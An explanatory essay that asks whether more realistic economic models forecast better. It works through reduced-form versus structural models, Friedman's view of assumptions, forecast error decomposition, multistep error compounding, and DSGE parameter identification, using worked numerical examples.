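# Do more realistic economic models forecast better?

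## What structural and reduced-form forecasting models are

Economic forecasters estimate future values of quantities such as output, inflation, unemployment and household spending. Central banks use forecasts to set interest rates, finance ministries to plan budgets, and firms to decide how much to produce. Forecasters use two broad kinds of model. A structural model has equations that describe the behaviour or technology behind the data, such as how households divide their income between spending and saving. A reduced-form model relates the variables statistically, without describing the behaviour or technology behind them. Economists have long disagreed about whether describing the economy more realistically makes forecasts more accurate or only adds more possible sources of error.

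One forecaster might predict next year's consumption, meaning everything households spend on goods and services, from past consumption alone. It grows by about 2% in a typical year, so this forecaster adds 2% to the latest figure. Another forecaster might model how households divide their income between saving and spending. This requires a rule for saving and a forecast of income, which depends on how much firms invest.

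The economist Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, wrote down about the smallest model of the household kind. Saving $S$ equals investment $I$ by definition. Saving and investment each depend on this year's income $Y$ and last year's income $Y_{-1}$, plus random disturbances $u$ and $v$:

$$S = I, \qquad S = \alpha_1 Y + \alpha_2 Y_{-1} + \alpha_0 + u, \qquad I = \beta_1 Y + \beta_2 Y_{-1} + \beta_0 + v$$

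Some invented numbers show how a forecast comes out of it. Let households save $0.3Y - 0.1Y_{-1}$ and let firms invest $0.1Y + 0.06Y_{-1} + 4.4$, with disturbances that average zero. Setting saving equal to investment and solving for income gives

$$Y = 0.8\,Y_{-1} + 22$$

If income this year is 100, the forecast for next year is 102. Saving is then 20.6, and consumption, the remainder, is 81.4.

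Households and firms no longer appear in the solved equation. It forecasts income from its own past, and a statistician with no theory of saving could have fitted the same line to the income data. "Reduced form" originally meant this solved version. Koopmans defined it as the structural equations solved for each variable the model explains, in terms of outside variables, past values and disturbances. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, gives essentially that definition and knows of no other formal one. But Mao and Xu (2020), in *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models*, note that applied economists now typically use the term for statistical models that weren't derived from a structure. Haile thinks most current uses are wrong or incoherent. The looser sense is the common one in forecasting, but the older sense explains why a structural model and a fitted line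 can give exactly the same forecast for next year.

### From extrapolation to simulated households

Forecasting models differ in how much economics they contain. The no-change rule, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t$, contains the least. It forecasts that next year's value will equal this year's. An autoregression (AR) forecasts a variable from its own past values. With one past value it is $\hat{y}_{t+1} = c + \phi y_t$, where the forecaster estimates $c$ and $\phi$ from past data.

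A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several variables together. Each variable has its own equation, which includes the past values of all the variables, so last year's interest rate and income can both help forecast consumption. Economic theory enters a VAR mainly through the choice of variables. A Bayesian VAR also pulls the coefficients towards values chosen in advance, often those of the no-change rule, to keep the model from fitting noise in the data.

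Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models describe a whole economy in which forward-looking households and firms optimise and random shocks cause the fluctuations. The usual reference point is the Smets-Wouters model of the United States, published in 2007. It has households, labour unions, a productive sector and a central bank that sets the short-term interest rate by a Taylor rule, a formula that links the rate to economic conditions such as inflation (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting*).

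To forecast with such a model, an economist first writes the decisions of all these actors as linear equations, some of which contain expectations of the future, and assumes that those expectations agree with the model's own predictions. An algorithm then solves the system, expressing each variable in terms of the current state of the economy and new shocks. Further equations link the solved model to data. Smets-Wouters uses seven series: output growth, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the short-term interest rate. Early DSGE modellers calibrated their parameters, setting them to chosen values. Later ones have mostly estimated them with Bayesian methods, which combine a prior range for each parameter with the data. The economist then runs the solved equations forward from the latest state, either setting future shocks to their average of zero or drawing many random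 shocks to get a range of outcomes. In a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, a newer type of DSGE model, households also differ in income and wealth.

Agent-based models describe individuals in the most detail. The modeller simulates thousands or millions of households and firms that follow rules of behaviour, such as "spend nine-tenths of income, and draw on savings after losing a job". A computer applies the rules period by period and adds up the spending. The forecast is the average of many runs with different random draws. Nothing requires the agents to optimise or the markets to clear.

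### Three meanings of realism

People who call for a more realistic model may want truer assumptions, more mechanisms (such as a banking sector or a housing market), or more free parameters. Free parameters are numbers that the forecaster estimates from the data, and having more of them lets the model fit more patterns. The three often increase together, which makes them easy to confuse, but any of them can increase while another stays the same or falls.

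A VAR with seven variables and four past values of each has 29 coefficients per equation, counting the constant, and 203 in all, but it contains no economic mechanisms. The Smets-Wouters model also covers seven series. It has many mechanisms but far fewer free parameters, because the theory ties the coefficients to one another. Which model is more detailed therefore depends on whether one counts parameters or mechanisms.

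A model can also gain mechanisms without adding much knowledge. Koopmans examined a proposal by the economist Mordecai Ezekiel to split investment into plant and equipment, housing, temporary items such as inventories, and a remainder from foreign trade and the government budget. The split expands the small saving model from three equations to six. Koopmans showed that if each component responds to the same two incomes, the split does not help work out how savers and investors behave. New variables that affect only some components, such as a building cycle specific to housing, do help.

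True assumptions sometimes leave a model with less freedom. For example, households cannot spend more than they have, and imposing this limit rules out patterns that an unrestricted equation could fit. False assumptions can also reduce a model's freedom. Mao and Xu simulated consumers choosing between two goods, with a parameter of 0.5 governing how readily they substitute one for the other, and then estimated a version of the model with that parameter wrongly fixed at −0.5. This version had the same mechanism and one fewer parameter to estimate. Calling a model "structural" doesn't establish whether its assumptions are true or how much freedom it has. Haile considers it a misuse to reserve the word for complex models, models with many assumptions about functional form, or models that include every mechanism.

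### Friedman's argument about assumptions

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a theory's false assumptions do not matter if its forecasts are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, this is by far the most influential work on economic method. Surveys in the 1930s and 1940s had cast doubt on the textbook claim that firms maximise profit, and critics took this as evidence against the theory. Friedman replied that a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, which in this case are market prices and quantities, not how managers describe their own reasoning.

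Friedman's leading example comes from physics. The formula $s = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$ gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum in time $t$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, yet the formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, though badly for a feather. One has to drop the ball and the feather to find out whether 15 is "close enough to zero" for each. In the same way, Friedman said, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and firms behave as if they maximised profit, because those that stray far from it tend not to survive. He went further and held that a good theory must be descriptively false, since it explains much by little and leaves out whatever turns out not to matter.

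A model that suits one question may not suit another. Friedman expected that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors, firms that sell an identical product and have no power over its price, would give a broadly correct prediction of how a cigarette tax affects retail prices. The same assumption gives the wrong prediction for price controls in the Second World War. Perfect competitors with rising costs and a fixed legal price would have cut production, but cigarette output rose substantially. Friedman thought each firm raised output to protect its market share and brand.

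The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered in an essay called *Why Look Under the Hood?* Even if people only want a used car to drive safely, economically and comfortably, he argued, a road test samples just a small part of its future performance, and a mechanic who opens the hood can learn something about the rest. The mechanic's inspection is most useful when the car has broken down or its owner plans to drive it in new conditions. Hausman argued that examining theories is useful for the same reason, because people want to use them in cases where nobody yet knows whether the predictions are right.

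I think Hausman has the better of this, and Friedman's own example helps him.

The cigarette case supports Hausman. Friedman wrote that economists would doubtless have seen beforehand that the competitive model was a false guide to price control. But they could have seen this only by considering how cigarette firms actually compete, which amounts to checking the model's assumption. Hausman's point is weaker when a model has a long record under stable conditions, and he grants that examining a model's parts adds less the more we know about its past performance.

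### How forecasters measure accuracy

Judging a theory by its predictions requires a standard of accuracy. Friedman noted that measurements of falling objects seldom match the formula exactly, and proposed comparing a theory with an equally acceptable rival and weighing any gain in accuracy against its cost. Forecasters routinely make this comparison with a rival they call a benchmark, often an autoregression (AR) or the no-change rule.

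The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

A lower RMSE is better, and squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. A forecaster who is wrong by 1 percentage point in each of four years has an RMSE of 1. So does a forecaster who is exactly right in three years and wrong by 2 points in the fourth, although the second forecaster's average miss is half as large. Some periods are easier to forecast than others, so an RMSE means little until it is divided by the benchmark's RMSE for the same period. A ratio of 0.9 means the forecast's RMSE is 10% smaller than the benchmark's. Economists then use statistical tests, such as the Diebold-Mariano test, to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

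The forecasts must also be out-of-sample, meaning they cover data the forecaster did not use to estimate the model. A model with enough free parameters can closely fit any past record, including noise that will not recur. In a typical test, the economist estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts the following quarters, then moves the date forward one quarter and repeats.

Data revisions complicate this. Statistical agencies publish early figures from incomplete sources and correct them later. In a real-time test, the economist uses only the figures available on the day of each forecast. In what Petropoulos and colleagues call a pseudo real-time test, the data stop at the same date but come from a later release. They warn that this may exaggerate a model's performance, because the revised data describe the recent past more accurately than the data forecasters had at the time.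 Even a proper real-time test mixes old observations that agencies have revised many times with recent ones that they have barely revised.

Results also depend on the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Starting from income of 100, the equation $Y = 0.8Y_{-1} + 22$ gives 102 after one year, 103.6 after two and 104.9 after three, eventually levelling off at 110. The no-change rule gives 100 throughout. The two forecasts differ by 2 at one year and by almost 10 in the distant future, so which model is more accurate can change with the horizon.

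### Forecasts and predictions about policy

These scores apply most directly to unconditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if households, firms and policymakers keep reacting as they usually do. But a finance ministry considering a new tax wants to predict the difference between consumption with the tax and consumption without it. Only one of those futures will occur, so nobody can observe the difference and score the prediction in the ordinary way.

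In the saving example, suppose a tax change leads households to save 0.31 of this year's income instead of 0.30. Solving the three equations again gives income of 97.1 and consumption of 77.0, down from 81.4. (The toy model exaggerates, since each unit of extra saving cuts income by almost five.) The old fitted line still gives income of 102. To work out the new figure, the economist has to know the saving rule itself, which cannot be learned here from past data on saving and income. Households that saved $0.5Y - 0.26Y_{-1} - 4.4$ would have produced the same forecasts of income and saving as the original rule. Koopmans explained that both behavioural equations connect the same variables, so statistics alone cannot tell them apart. In linear models like this one, enough data will always be sufficient to learn the coefficients of the solved form, which are all an unconditional forecast needs.

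Haile points out that a reduced form can answer "what if" questions that don't change how outside variables map to outcomes. In Koopmans's example of a crop market where rainfall affects supply, a fitted relation between rainfall and price is enough to predict the price in a dry summer if similar summers have happened before. A new sales tax changes that relation, so predicting its effect requires knowing how buyers and sellers each respond. Even a structural model fails if those responses change with the policy, which is the main point of the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique.

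Mao and Xu use simulated data to show that a model that fits better at familiar prices can predict worse at new ones. They generated purchases by consumers who maximised their satisfaction within a fixed budget, then fitted a quadratic curve relating quantity to price. The curve matched the data well over the prices in the sample but was badly wrong beyond them. A structural model with the wrong substitution parameter fitted worse than the curve within that range but predicted much better outside it. Choosing between the two by RMSE at the sampled prices alone would therefore have favoured the curve. The structural model's advantage is partly due to the design, since the simulated consumers maximised within a budget, as the model assumed, and real consumers may not.

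## How an added assumption changes the size of a forecast error

An RMSE measures the size of a model's errors but not their causes. A forecaster deciding whether to add an interest rate, a banking sector or a rule for household saving needs to know which errors the addition will remove and which it will introduce. Statisticians work this out by splitting the expected squared error into parts.

### Noise, omission and estimation

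Suppose an outcome $y$ equals $f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the part that depends on known conditions $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster estimates $f$ from past data and gets $\hat{f}$. The expected squared error of the forecast is then

$$E\big[(y - \hat{f})^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(E[\hat{f}] - f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{f})$$

No model can remove the noise, $\sigma^2$. The middle term is the squared bias, the error that comes from leaving something out of the model or describing it wrongly. It would remain even with unlimited data. The last term, the estimation variance, exists because the data are limited. An economist who fits a saving rule to data from 1960 to 2000 will get a somewhat different coefficient from one who uses data from 1980 to 2020, even if households behaved the same way throughout.

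Adding a real cause to a statistical model usually lowers the bias and raises the estimation variance. The total can go either way, so a model that omits real causes sometimes forecasts better than the complete one. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the condition for a linear regression. Leaving out $q$ variables that truly affect the outcome lowers the expected squared error if

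$$q\,\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2' (I - H_1) X_2\, \beta_2$$

The right-hand side is the part of the omitted variables' contribution that the remaining variables don't account for, squared and summed over the sample. Leaving variables out therefore reduces forecast error when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is short, or the omitted variables closely track the ones in the model.

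A false model can forecast better than a true one because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. This is a problem for Friedman's view that economists should judge theories by their predictions. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan, who warned in 1991 against concluding that the model that predicts better is the truer one.

### When adding a true variable helps

Suppose the true relation is $y = a + bx + \varepsilon$, where $x$ averages zero and the forecaster knows its value when making the forecast. Ignoring $x$ adds $bx$ to the error of each forecast, which raises the expected squared error by $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(x)$.

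A forecaster who includes $x$ has to estimate $b$ from $T$ past observations. The estimate $\hat{b}$ has a sampling variance of about $\sigma^2 / (T\,\mathrm{var}(x))$. The resulting forecast error is $(\hat{b} - b)x$, and its average square is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T\,\mathrm{var}(x)} \times \mathrm{var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

The variance of $x$ cancels, so every estimated coefficient costs about $\sigma^2/T$ whatever it measures. Adding the variable helps only if

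$$b^2\,\mathrm{var}(x) > \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Suppose the noise in a forecast of economic growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that $\sigma^2 = 4$. A typical movement in $x$ changes growth by 0.2 points, so including $x$ reduces the expected squared error by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. With 80 quarters of data (twenty years), estimating its coefficient adds $4/80 = 0.05$, so the forecaster does better to leave $x$ out even though it affects growth. With 200 quarters, estimation adds only 0.02, and including $x$ improves the forecast. The two effects are equal at 100 quarters.

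One such decision hardly changes the forecast error. At 80 quarters the two models have RMSEs of about 2.010 and 2.012. But the added errors accumulate when a model has many coefficients. Thirty variables with no effect would add at least 1.5 to the squared error at 80 quarters, raising the RMSE from 2.0 to more than 2.3. Coroneo (2025) similarly argues in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that complex models at central banks may look more accurate but often forecast worse because they have so many parameters.

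If $x$ moves together with a variable already in the model, it has less to add. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, include this overlap in the rule. They define

$$\psi^2 = \frac{T\,b^2\,(1 - \rho^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the new variable and the existing one, and the new variable has a variance of 1. Including it lowers the error one step ahead when $\psi^2$ exceeds $T/(T+2)$, which is very close to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain in the growth example drops from 0.04 to 0.014, and the forecaster would need about 280 quarters, or seventy years, to break even.

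Even when data are plentiful, a variable can be useless if it overlaps with information already in the model. Shmueli describes a contest Netflix ran to predict how customers would rate films. A team that later shared the grand prize tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. Those facts explain some of what people like, but they did not improve the team's best models, which already used a huge number of ratings.

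In practice the forecaster doesn't know $b$ and has to test whether the estimated effect is large enough to keep the variable. Castle and colleagues calculate that the variable should stay if the square of its t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) is greater than about 2. This is a 16% significance level, looser than the 5% level that economists usually apply. With 50 observations, they find that testing at 5% reduces the expected squared error by 1.8% compared with always keeping the variable if the variable is irrelevant, but increases it by as much as 3% if the variable has a moderate effect. The threshold of 1 for $\psi$ still applied when they let the economy shift, although keeping irrelevant variables that shift can make forecasts worse.

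### Variables that need forecasts of their own

The derivation assumed that the forecaster already knows $x$, which is true of last month's rainfall but not of next year's interest rate. If the forecaster has to predict $x$ as well, then $x$ is the sum of a predictable part $\hat{x}$ and a surprise $e$. Even someone who knew $b$ exactly would miss by $b\,e$, so the gain from including the variable shrinks from $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(x)$ to $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(\hat{x})$.

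Suppose that last quarter's value of $x$ predicts 25% of the variance of $x$ this quarter. In the growth example, the gain from including $x$ then falls from 0.04 to 0.01. A forecaster who relates growth directly to last quarter's $x$ still has to estimate one coefficient, which adds 0.02 to the error with 200 quarters of data. Including $x$ therefore makes the forecast worse, although it helped when the current value was known. The forecaster would need 400 quarters of data, or 100 years, for the gain to match the added error.

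Adding $x$ to the model can increase the forecast error if $x$ itself is forecast poorly. If $x$ varies randomly around its average from one quarter to the next, the no-change rule forecasts it with an average squared error of twice its variance. Including $x$ then raises the model's squared error by 0.04, even if $b$ is known perfectly. Castle and colleagues also found that forecasting the added variables with the no-change rule gave larger errors than using their past averages, except where a variable with a sizeable effect had just moved to a new level.

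To forecast inflation, the Bank of England needs a path for its own future policy rate, and it uses the path that financial markets expect. Coroneo compared those expectations with the actual rate since November 2004 and found them poor predictors. In 2010 and 2011 markets expected increases that never came, and in more recent years they repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank set. Interest rates do affect inflation, but including that effect in a model adds little accuracy when the assumed rate path is wrong. Even so, Coroneo found that the Bank's forecasts overall significantly outperformed common time-series benchmarks.

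Petropoulos and colleagues draw a similar distinction about very large datasets. These have clearly helped with nowcasting (estimating the current state of the economy before the official figures appear) because the added series already exist. The benefit is less clear for forecasts of the future, where the added variables are as uncertain as the variable being forecast.

### How errors compound over the horizon

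Many models forecast one quarter at a time and use each forecast as an input to the next, so an error in a coefficient affects the calculation at every step. In an autoregression for a variable that returns gradually to its average, a deviation of 1 today shrinks on average to $\phi^h$ after $h$ quarters, where $\phi$ is the variable's true persistence. A forecaster who overestimates the persistence by $\delta$ predicts $(\phi + \delta)^h$ instead.

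With a true persistence of 0.90 and an estimate of 0.95, the forecast goes wrong as follows:

| Quarters ahead | True average deviation | Forecast deviation | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.663 | 0.233 |
| 13 | 0.254 | 0.513 | 0.259 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.129 | 0.114 |

An error of this size in the coefficient is common, because the standard error of an estimated persistence is about $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/T}$, or 0.049 with 80 quarters of data.

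*The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) uses this formula and describes the result as exponential divergence, which is too strong for a variable that returns to its average. The miss nearly quintuples over two years, peaks after about three, and then fades, because both the forecast and the true value approach the average. The miss grows without limit only if the estimated persistence is above 1. At 1.02, for example, the forecast deviation would more than double over forty quarters, while the true deviation would almost disappear.

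Errors from new shocks also grow with the horizon, usually by more than the error from assuming the wrong persistence. If shocks with a standard deviation of 1 arrive every quarter, even a forecaster who knows the true persistence has an RMSE of 2.07 at eight quarters. Using 0.95 instead of the true value raises the RMSE only to 2.08 when the starting deviation is 1, but to 2.38 in a deep recession that begins with a deviation of 5.

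Moreira tested how forecast errors compound, using Portuguese public spending on IT services from 2012 to 2024, ten forecasting methods, and data at six frequencies from annual to daily. A one-year forecast takes one step with annual data and 365 with daily data. On daily data, the Holt-Winters method, which extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, missed the year's total by 426%. A linear regression's error stayed between 16.1% and 17.0% at every frequency. A neural network had the smallest error on daily data, 4.35%, though that figure comes from a single training run. Moreira attributes compounding to feeding forecasts back into the model. These results give no reason to think that complexity causes it, since Holt-Winters is much simpler than a neural network.

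Forecasters can avoid the feedback by fitting a separate equation for each horizon, for example by relating unemployment six months ahead directly to today's figures. This is called a direct forecast, and the step-by-step version is called an iterated forecast. Direct forecasts are more robust if the one-step model is wrong, but they use the data less efficiently. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared the two on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

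The iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon, although the differences were modest. Direct forecasts did better for wages, prices and money, but only when the iterated models used few past values. This is good evidence that compounding errors don't necessarily make long forecasts much less accurate. However, the comparison included only autoregressions and two-variable VARs, and a model with many false mechanisms could do worse.

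In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann use theory and simulations to show that iterated forecasts tend to be more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, while direct forecasts may be more accurate if the model gets the dynamics wrong. They also added information from other variables to forecasts of the same 170 series, condensing it into a few common factors to limit the number of coefficients. This improved the forecasts of many series, particularly at short horizons, as one would expect if the added information is itself hard to predict far ahead.

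*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes a compromise in which a one-step model is fitted to minimise its errors over several steps. This reduces the compounding of errors without adding parameters.

### Do ten doubtful assumptions leave a model at 35%?

A common objection to detailed models is that each assumption added for realism makes the forecast less trustworthy, because it lowers the chance that all the assumptions are true. If a model rests on ten independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With twenty such assumptions, the chance falls to about 12%.

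The arithmetic is right, but a forecaster faces a different question. Hardly any assumption in an economic model is exactly true. If a model assumes that households save exactly 30% of each extra unit of income, that figure might be off by 1 percentage point or by 20. The effect on the forecast is the size of that error multiplied by how strongly the forecast depends on the saving rate. In the growth example, the forecaster who left out $x$ was assuming that it had no effect. This assumption was certainly false, but with 80 quarters of data it still gave the better forecast.

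The objection also covers only the assumptions that a detailed model states openly. An autoregression for output contains no saving rule or interest rate, but it assumes that only past output helps predict output and that its coefficients stay the same. These assumptions are at least as doubtful as those of most structural models. A fair comparison would have to include them, and the result would then depend on which model's errors are larger.

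Errors measured in points also add up differently from probabilities. Suppose ten assumptions each contribute an error with a typical size of 1 point. If the errors are independent, some push the forecast up and others push it down, and the typical total is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points. If they are perfectly correlated, they all push the same way and the total is 10. In general, for $n$ errors of typical size $s$ with a correlation of $r$ between each pair,

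$$\text{total} = s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0.3 between the errors gives a total error of 6.1 points, nearly twice the figure for independent errors. Errors in economic models can be correlated because the models' parts often share an input. If a forecaster misses a recession, the forecasts of consumption, investment, employment and tax revenue will probably all be too high.

Errors can also cancel, so adding a true mechanism may make a forecast worse. Suppose a model omits two effects on next year's output, one that raises it by 0.5 points and another that lowers it by 0.4. Its forecast is too low by only 0.1. If the economist adds only the effect that raises output, the model becomes more realistic, but its forecast is now too high by 0.4.

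Multiplying probabilities is appropriate when a prediction requires every step to happen. For example, a sequence in which a large bank fails, lending then collapses and house prices fall as a result is less likely than any one of those events. But a forecast of next year's output can be accurate even if several of the model's assumptions turn out to be wrong, provided the effects on output are small or offset each other.

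### Splitting a series by its causes

Dividing a forecast into parts can make it more accurate because independent errors partly cancel. For instance, road deaths equal the miles people drive multiplied by the deaths per mile. If a forecaster typically misses each part by 3%, and the two errors are independent, the forecast of total deaths will typically miss by about 4.2%. The split makes the forecast more accurate if a direct forecast of deaths would typically miss by more than that.

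This is most likely when different forces act on the parts. Traffic tends to grow with population and income, while safer cars and roads reduce deaths per mile. A trend line fitted to total deaths combines both effects, so it becomes inaccurate when either one speeds up or slows down. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) proposed a simple way for forecasters to record what they know about such influences. They label each one as growth, decay, supporting (it reinforces the current trend), opposing (it works against the trend) or regressing (it pulls the series back towards some usual level). Using these labels to weight extrapolation methods improved average accuracy.

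Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, then tested splitting series whose causes conflict. They expected this to help only if the forecaster knows enough about the subject to find components that each have consistent causes, and can forecast each component fairly accurately. The forecaster can check the accuracy beforehand by testing the component forecasts on earlier data.

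Their test used 12 annual series, each 16 to 56 years long, on car accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. The researchers made 800 forecasts, from one to ten years ahead. Splitting reduced the median absolute percentage error by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met the conditions, and made little difference in the other three.

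Few additions to a forecasting model bring a gain that large. It came from knowledge about causes, so it is some of the clearest support for adding structure. But the evidence is thin, because the 800 forecasts come from only 12 series, and Armstrong and colleagues selected series with conflicting causes, where the method had the best chance of working. None of the series describes a whole economy. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) reviewed earlier research in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* and reported a smaller gain, a 35% reduction in error from decomposition in general.

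The conditions also explain why more detail often fails to help. When a variable is split into parts that have the same causes, as in Koopmans's investment example, the forecaster has more series to predict but no new knowledge to predict them with.

### How theory can reduce estimation error

So far each addition has brought more coefficients to estimate. Economic theory can reduce the number by ruling out some coefficients and linking others together. In the earlier example, the previous value of $x$ predicts 25% of its variance. With 200 quarters of data, relating growth directly to last quarter's $x$ made the forecast worse, because the added information reduced the error by 0.01 but estimation increased it by 0.02.

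Suppose the forecaster assumes, on theoretical grounds, that last quarter's $x$ affects growth only by changing this quarter's $x$. The forecaster can then estimate two links, from last quarter's $x$ to this quarter's and from this quarter's $x$ to growth, and multiply them. The link to growth can be estimated more precisely this way because actual $x$ varies much more than its predictable part. The forecast error added by estimation falls to about 0.005, so $x$ is worth including again. The extra equation and assumption make the model's forecasts more accurate, but the forecasts are biased if the assumption is false.

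A DSGE model applies restrictions like this throughout the economy. A seven-variable VAR with four past values of each variable has 203 coefficients. The Smets-Wouters model has 59 parameters, of which economists normally estimate 36, calculate 18 from the others and fix 5 in advance, according to McDonald and Shalizi (2022) in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. Comparing 36 with 203 slightly understates the difference, because the 36 include the sizes of seven shocks and the 203 include no shock sizes.

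The rule of $\sigma^2/T$ per coefficient gives a rough estimate of how much the theory's restrictions reduce forecast error. With 200 quarters of data and $\sigma = 2$, the 29 coefficients in each VAR equation add 0.58 to the expected squared error. The Smets-Wouters model has about five estimated parameters for each series, which would add about 0.10. The difference is 0.48, so the restrictions could bias the forecasts by a typical 0.7 points (the square root of 0.48) before the VAR became more accurate. With 80 quarters they could bias the forecasts by 1.1 points, and with 1,000 quarters by only 0.3. False restrictions help most when data are scarce, and with enough data the VAR will be more accurate unless the restrictions are exactly right.

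These figures probably overstate the benefit of the theory. The rule comes from ordinary regression, and the parameters of a DSGE model enter its equations in more complicated ways. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) estimated the same 36 parameters while allowing that the model may be wrong, and the standard errors were almost always larger than those calculated by assuming the model is correct. Forecasters also rarely use a VAR with 203 unrestricted coefficients. A Bayesian VAR provides part of the same benefit without any economic theory.

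A false restriction can still reduce error. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) proves this for estimating $n$ averages from $n$ noisy observations using a linear model with $p$ coefficients. The model's estimates are more accurate than the raw observations as long as its total squared misspecification is less than $(n-p)\sigma^2$, the noise it removes. Some mixture of the two is always at least as accurate as either one alone, though finding the best mixture requires knowing how wrong the model is.

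Calibration is the simplest restriction. In the persistence example, a forecaster who fixed the value at 0.95 without looking at data would be wrong by 0.05. Estimating it from 76 quarters gives a typical error of the same size. The fixed value would usually be more accurate than the estimate in a shorter sample and less accurate in a longer one. This comparison doesn't hold for a badly chosen value, like the wrong substitution parameter in Mao and Xu's simulation.

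Economists who find a fault in a DSGE model often add a friction or a shock, which offsets some of the reduction in parameters. McDonald and Shalizi consider it at least questionable, statistically, to always respond to defects by making the model more complex. The added estimation error can be small. With 200 quarters of data, three new parameters in a seven-series model would add roughly 0.01 to the squared error of each series. A friction that explains only a little can therefore improve the forecasts, as long as it reduces bias by more than that. The friction may also create bias if errors that used to cancel no longer do, and it has to make up for that too.

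## Whether there is enough data to estimate a detailed model

Quarterly accounts for the United States begin in the late 1940s, so an economist has about 300 observations of output, and often closer to 250 for which every series in a model is available. The rule of $\sigma^2/T$ per parameter roughly measures how much estimation adds to forecast error, but not whether the estimates are close to the truth, which matters for predicting the effects of a new tax or interest rate. Some parameters are unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data would not reveal their values. Many others are identified in principle, but 250 quarters are too few to estimate them with any precision.

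### Two mechanisms with the same effect

In the Smets-Wouters model, inflation responds slowly to firms' costs for two reasons. Only some firms can choose a new price in a given quarter. Those that can are cautious, because customers become more sensitive to a firm's price as it rises above its rivals' prices. Let $\xi$ be the share of firms that cannot choose a new price, and let $\varepsilon$ be the "curvature" of demand, which measures how fast that sensitivity increases. If one ignores discounting and sets the fixed-cost share at one half, the response of inflation to costs is proportional to

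$$\frac{(1-\xi)^2}{\xi\,(1 + 0.5\,\varepsilon)}$$

We can estimate this fraction from the data, but not the two numbers inside it. The fraction equals 0.028 if the curvature is 10 and two-thirds of firms can't change their prices each quarter. It also equals 0.028 if there is no curvature and 85% of firms can't change their prices. Firms wait an average of three quarters to change a price in the first economy and six and a half in the second, yet both economies produce the same data and the same forecasts, like Koopmans's two saving rules. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, is therefore the same for both pairs of numbers and for every pair between them that gives the same fraction.

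In *Local Identification in DSGE Models*, Iskrev (2009) showed how to find such cases before estimating the model. The method calculates how a small change in each parameter alters the variances and covariances the model implies for the observed series. A parameter fails the test if changing it has no effect, or if changes in other parameters can reproduce the effect exactly. In the Smets-Wouters model, price stickiness cannot be distinguished from the curvature of demand for goods, and wage stickiness cannot be distinguished from the corresponding curvature for labour. Smets and Wouters avoided the problem by fixing both curvatures at 10.

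Iskrev fixed the curvatures, took the growth rate from the trend in the data, and tested the other parameters at a million random points. The model had a unique solution at 968,318 of them, and all but three of these passed. Passing means that no nearby set of parameters produces the same data, though a distant set still might. Komunjer and Ng derived a similar test in 2009.

### Parameters that would take centuries to estimate

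A likelihood that is nearly flat causes trouble too. In *Evaluating the strength of identification in DSGE models*, Iskrev (2010) used a lower limit on the standard error of any unbiased estimate:

$$\text{standard error} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta\,(1-\varrho^2)}}$$

$\Delta$ measures how sharply the likelihood falls when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. The correlation $\varrho$ measures how closely changes in the other parameters can reproduce that effect. If they can reproduce it perfectly, $\varrho$ is 1 and the parameter is unidentified. At 0.99 the parameter is identified, but its standard error is seven times what it would be if the economist already knew the others. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this takes fifty times as much data. If 250 quarters would have been enough with the other parameters known, the economist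 now needs about 12,500 quarters, or more than 3,000 years.

Iskrev calculated these limits for the 156 quarters that Smets and Wouters used. The best-identified parameters, including the trend growth rate and the persistence of productivity shocks, were at least 15 times as large as their minimum standard errors. The worst-identified parameters, including the discount factor, which measures households' patience, and the parameter that governs how labour supply responds to wages, were between 0.4 and 2.2 times as large.

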